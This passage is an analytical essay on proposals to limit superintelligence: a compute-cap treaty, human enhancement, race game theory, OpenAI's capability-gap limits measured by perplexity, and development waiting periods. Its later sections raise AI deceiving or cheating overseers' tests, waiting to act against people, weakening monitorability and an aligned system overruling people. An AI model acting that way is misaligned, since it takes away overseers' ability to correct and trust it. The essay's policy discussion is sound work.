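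Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitors those above 10²². Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, twenty times the limit. Anyone who owned more than 16 H100s, a standard AI chip in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. People could keep using existing AI systems.

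The two limits work together. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and realistically 40% of that in training. A hidden cluster of sixteen H100s, just small enough to escape monitoring, would do about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second and need about five years to reach 10²⁴.

### Would abler people make AI safer?

Bostrom made the general case for enhancing human intelligence before building superintelligence in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. He expects more intelligent people to speed up research on both AI and how to control it. But he thinks they would help more with control, because AI can be built largely by trial and error, while control may have to work the first time and so requires foresight, where extra intelligence should be most useful.

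Speeding up AI research and control research equally would not make control research finish first. Suppose that, at today's pace, superintelligence is 20 years away and a solution to control is 40 years away. If enhanced researchers double the speed of both, superintelligence arrives in 10 years, when control research is only half done, and the solution arrives in 20. To have the solution in time, they would have to speed up control research at least twice as much as AI research.

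Bostrom may be right about foresight, but his argument doesn't cover where enhanced people would choose to work. AI companies pay extremely well and offer interesting problems, and they would surely try to hire the most brilliant graduates of 2048. In a race, enhancement could therefore raise a as well as h. A halt removes most of this danger while it lasts, which is a good reason for Yudkowsky and Soares to put the halt first.

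More intelligent people are also not necessarily wiser. Yudkowsky and Soares blame the danger on AI developers, who are already much more intelligent than average. Intelligence helps people find flaws in a plan, but it also helps them rationalize what they already wanted to do. Enhanced people would have rivalries and ambitions, and a few might want power over everyone else. A government could try to select for caution or honesty too, but polygenic scores predict personality even less well than they predict intelligence, and few people would trust a government to pick the right personality.

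### Making a halt hold

Governments have some chance of tracking chips, because the most advanced ones come from a few factories, all of which depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Ideas for training AI with less computing are much harder to track. If such ideas cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold each year, which is close to Epoch's estimate for language models, then in five years a legal run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. Scher and colleagues therefore propose to ban some research as well as large training runs. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

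Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks fail and China is determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing the race. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a country that slowed down alone couldn't gain enough time.

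Whether rivals would stop depends largely on what they think would happen to the winner. Amadori and colleagues distinguish a *dominance doctrine*, in which the first country to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over the others, from an *extinction doctrine*, in which that country loses control of it and everyone suffers. People who hold these views largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether anyone could control it.

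The effect of that disagreement is easy to see with invented numbers. Let two equally strong states each value the present balance of power at 50, winning the race with a controllable superintelligence at 100, losing to one at 0, and a superintelligence that nobody controls at −100. Let p be the chance that a superintelligence gets out of control. If one state halts, the other can expect

100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p

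from racing alone. This is more than 50 if p is below 25%, so each state would be tempted to cheat on an agreement. If p is above 25%, each would rather halt together than race alone, and needs only to be sure that the other has really stopped. But if one state is already racing, the other still does better by joining in, since that gives it an even chance of winning and, in this simple model, doesn't change p.

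Evidence about the danger of AI could therefore help bring about a halt as much as better inspections could. Both are necessary, because even a state terrified of superintelligence will race if it thinks its rival is racing in secret.

### The cost of delay

A halt also means going without any benefits a safe superintelligence would have provided. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

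About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a third of those deaths, a 20-year halt would lead to 400 million deaths that AI could have prevented. About 8 billion people are alive today, so lowering the chance of human extinction by five percentage points would save the same number on average. By this crude count, the halt is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than five points. Bensinger and colleagues consider extinction the expected outcome of building superintelligence with current methods, so for them the halt is clearly worthwhile. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should reject a 20-year halt on these figures, because even a perfect one could cut the risk by only one point.

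The count leaves out everyone not yet born. Including them would strengthen the case for a halt, since extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. The count also assumes the halt works. If the halt collapsed after ten years and the race resumed with better chips and less caution, people would have suffered much of the harm of delay for little or no protection.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

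On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that people should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin reports their two principles, that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a company should show it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. In the symbols above, A may rise when H or M does.

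The test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. This is a sensible place to start, since the UK AI Security Institute has found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening. It also means that OpenAI's plan doesn't depend on making people more intelligent, because better monitoring alone could raise the limit.

But Altman and Brockman don't give a number for the first limit, name anyone to check that companies comply, or propose a penalty for those that don't. Downes (2026), commenting on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman for worrying about progress he is driving himself.

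Landymore's jibe is a bit unfair, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, and it wants shared rules for that reason. Downes's objection is stronger, because a limit that can always be loosened and has no specified starting level doesn't yet forbid anything. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, notes that Altman and Brockman also don't mention governments, although a government is the obvious candidate to enforce a limit on competing companies.

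The phrase "relative to people" also leaves a loophole, because H could mean the ability of an ordinary person, an expert, or an expert with AI assistants. If H includes the assistants, every new model counts as making people more capable and so raises its own limit. OpenAI would have a financial interest in how H is defined, because it sells AI assistants and has invested in Merge Labs, which hopes to connect brains to computers.

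### Perplexity as the measure

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress mainly by *perplexity*, alongside other evaluations. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how surprised it is by the token that actually comes next. If the model gave the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity on that text is

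(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/N).

For example, if a model gives the first of two tokens a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty equals that of a uniform choice among four options. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that intelligence comes from training a good predictor, and that the rest of AI development mostly harnesses it. To predict the next line of a new proof, for example, a model needs to follow the mathematics. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, even though they help its competitors, in the hope that other companies would agree to compare theirs.

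A big practical advantage of basing a cap on perplexity is that developers can forecast it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final score on OpenAI's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A regulator could therefore refuse a training run before it started, instead of finding out afterwards that the model was too capable.

The abilities that come with a given score are much harder to forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Mowshowitz likes the measure but points out that it covers only *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-5.2 came nearly three years after GPT-4 and is far more capable, but by OpenAI's figures the two differ little in perplexity. Most of the progress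 between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. A cap on perplexity alone, set just below GPT-4's score in 2023, would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models both give the word "unhappy" a probability of 1/9. If one model treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 9. If the other splits it into "un" and "happy" and gives each part a probability of 1/3, its perplexity is 3. Calculating the score per character instead of per token removes this problem, but the companies would still have to test on the same text, and that text couldn't be in any model's training data. According to Faisal, outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code.

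Perplexity also doesn't sensibly measure human ability. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that humans predict the next token worse than even fairly small language models of the time. By this measure AI passed people years ago, when it was still much worse than them at most jobs. So a perplexity score can show that a new model is more capable than the last one, but not how far either is ahead of its overseers. Measuring that gap would take direct tests of whether people can catch the model's mistakes and deceptions.

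### Speed limits

In September, Amodei wrote that companies must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a leading model before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days and has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

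Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of how AI might speed up its own development. In it, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were short because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and wants the driver to stop. He had earlier likened Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but now thinks 85 would be closer.

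A speed limit slows AI's improvement, but the gap between AI and people stays bounded only if AI improves no faster than people do. Otherwise AI still leaves people behind, only later. The extra time could be valuable if people used it to improve oversight or agree on a real cap, and Amodei hopes that another year or two would greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, his waiting periods wouldn't provide that much time.

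### Aligned but beyond control

In making OpenAI's case for a cap, Altman and Brockman write that even if developers build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If so, people would need to limit the gap between AI's capabilities and their own even after solving alignment.

Others put alignment first. Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. None of these requires people to be as intelligent as the model. *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) likewise treats the motives of AI systems as the core of the technical problem. A baby, for example, is safe with its mother because of what she wants, not because it can check her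 decisions. However, Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

This disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. If the term includes corrigibility, a perfectly aligned system stops when people tell it to, however intelligent it is, and in that sense it is under control. If the term means only that the system aims for what is best for people, the system might overrule them, as the self-driving car overrules the toddler.

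Even an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down could leave them with little real control. Ministers who pick between economic plans they can't understand, for example, only appear to be deciding. An honest system would try to explain the plans in simpler terms, but it would have to choose what to leave out.

People also have to find out whether a system is aligned. If they can't understand what it does, a perfectly aligned superintelligence may look the same to them as one that is waiting for a chance to act against them. Protection from a superintelligence would come from alignment, and a smaller gap between human and AI intelligence makes alignment easier to check. A cap is most valuable while nobody can tell the two systems apart. Once people have a test that a superintelligence can't cheat, they could safely let the gap grow much wider, though they would still have to decide how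 many choices they wanted to understand for themselves.
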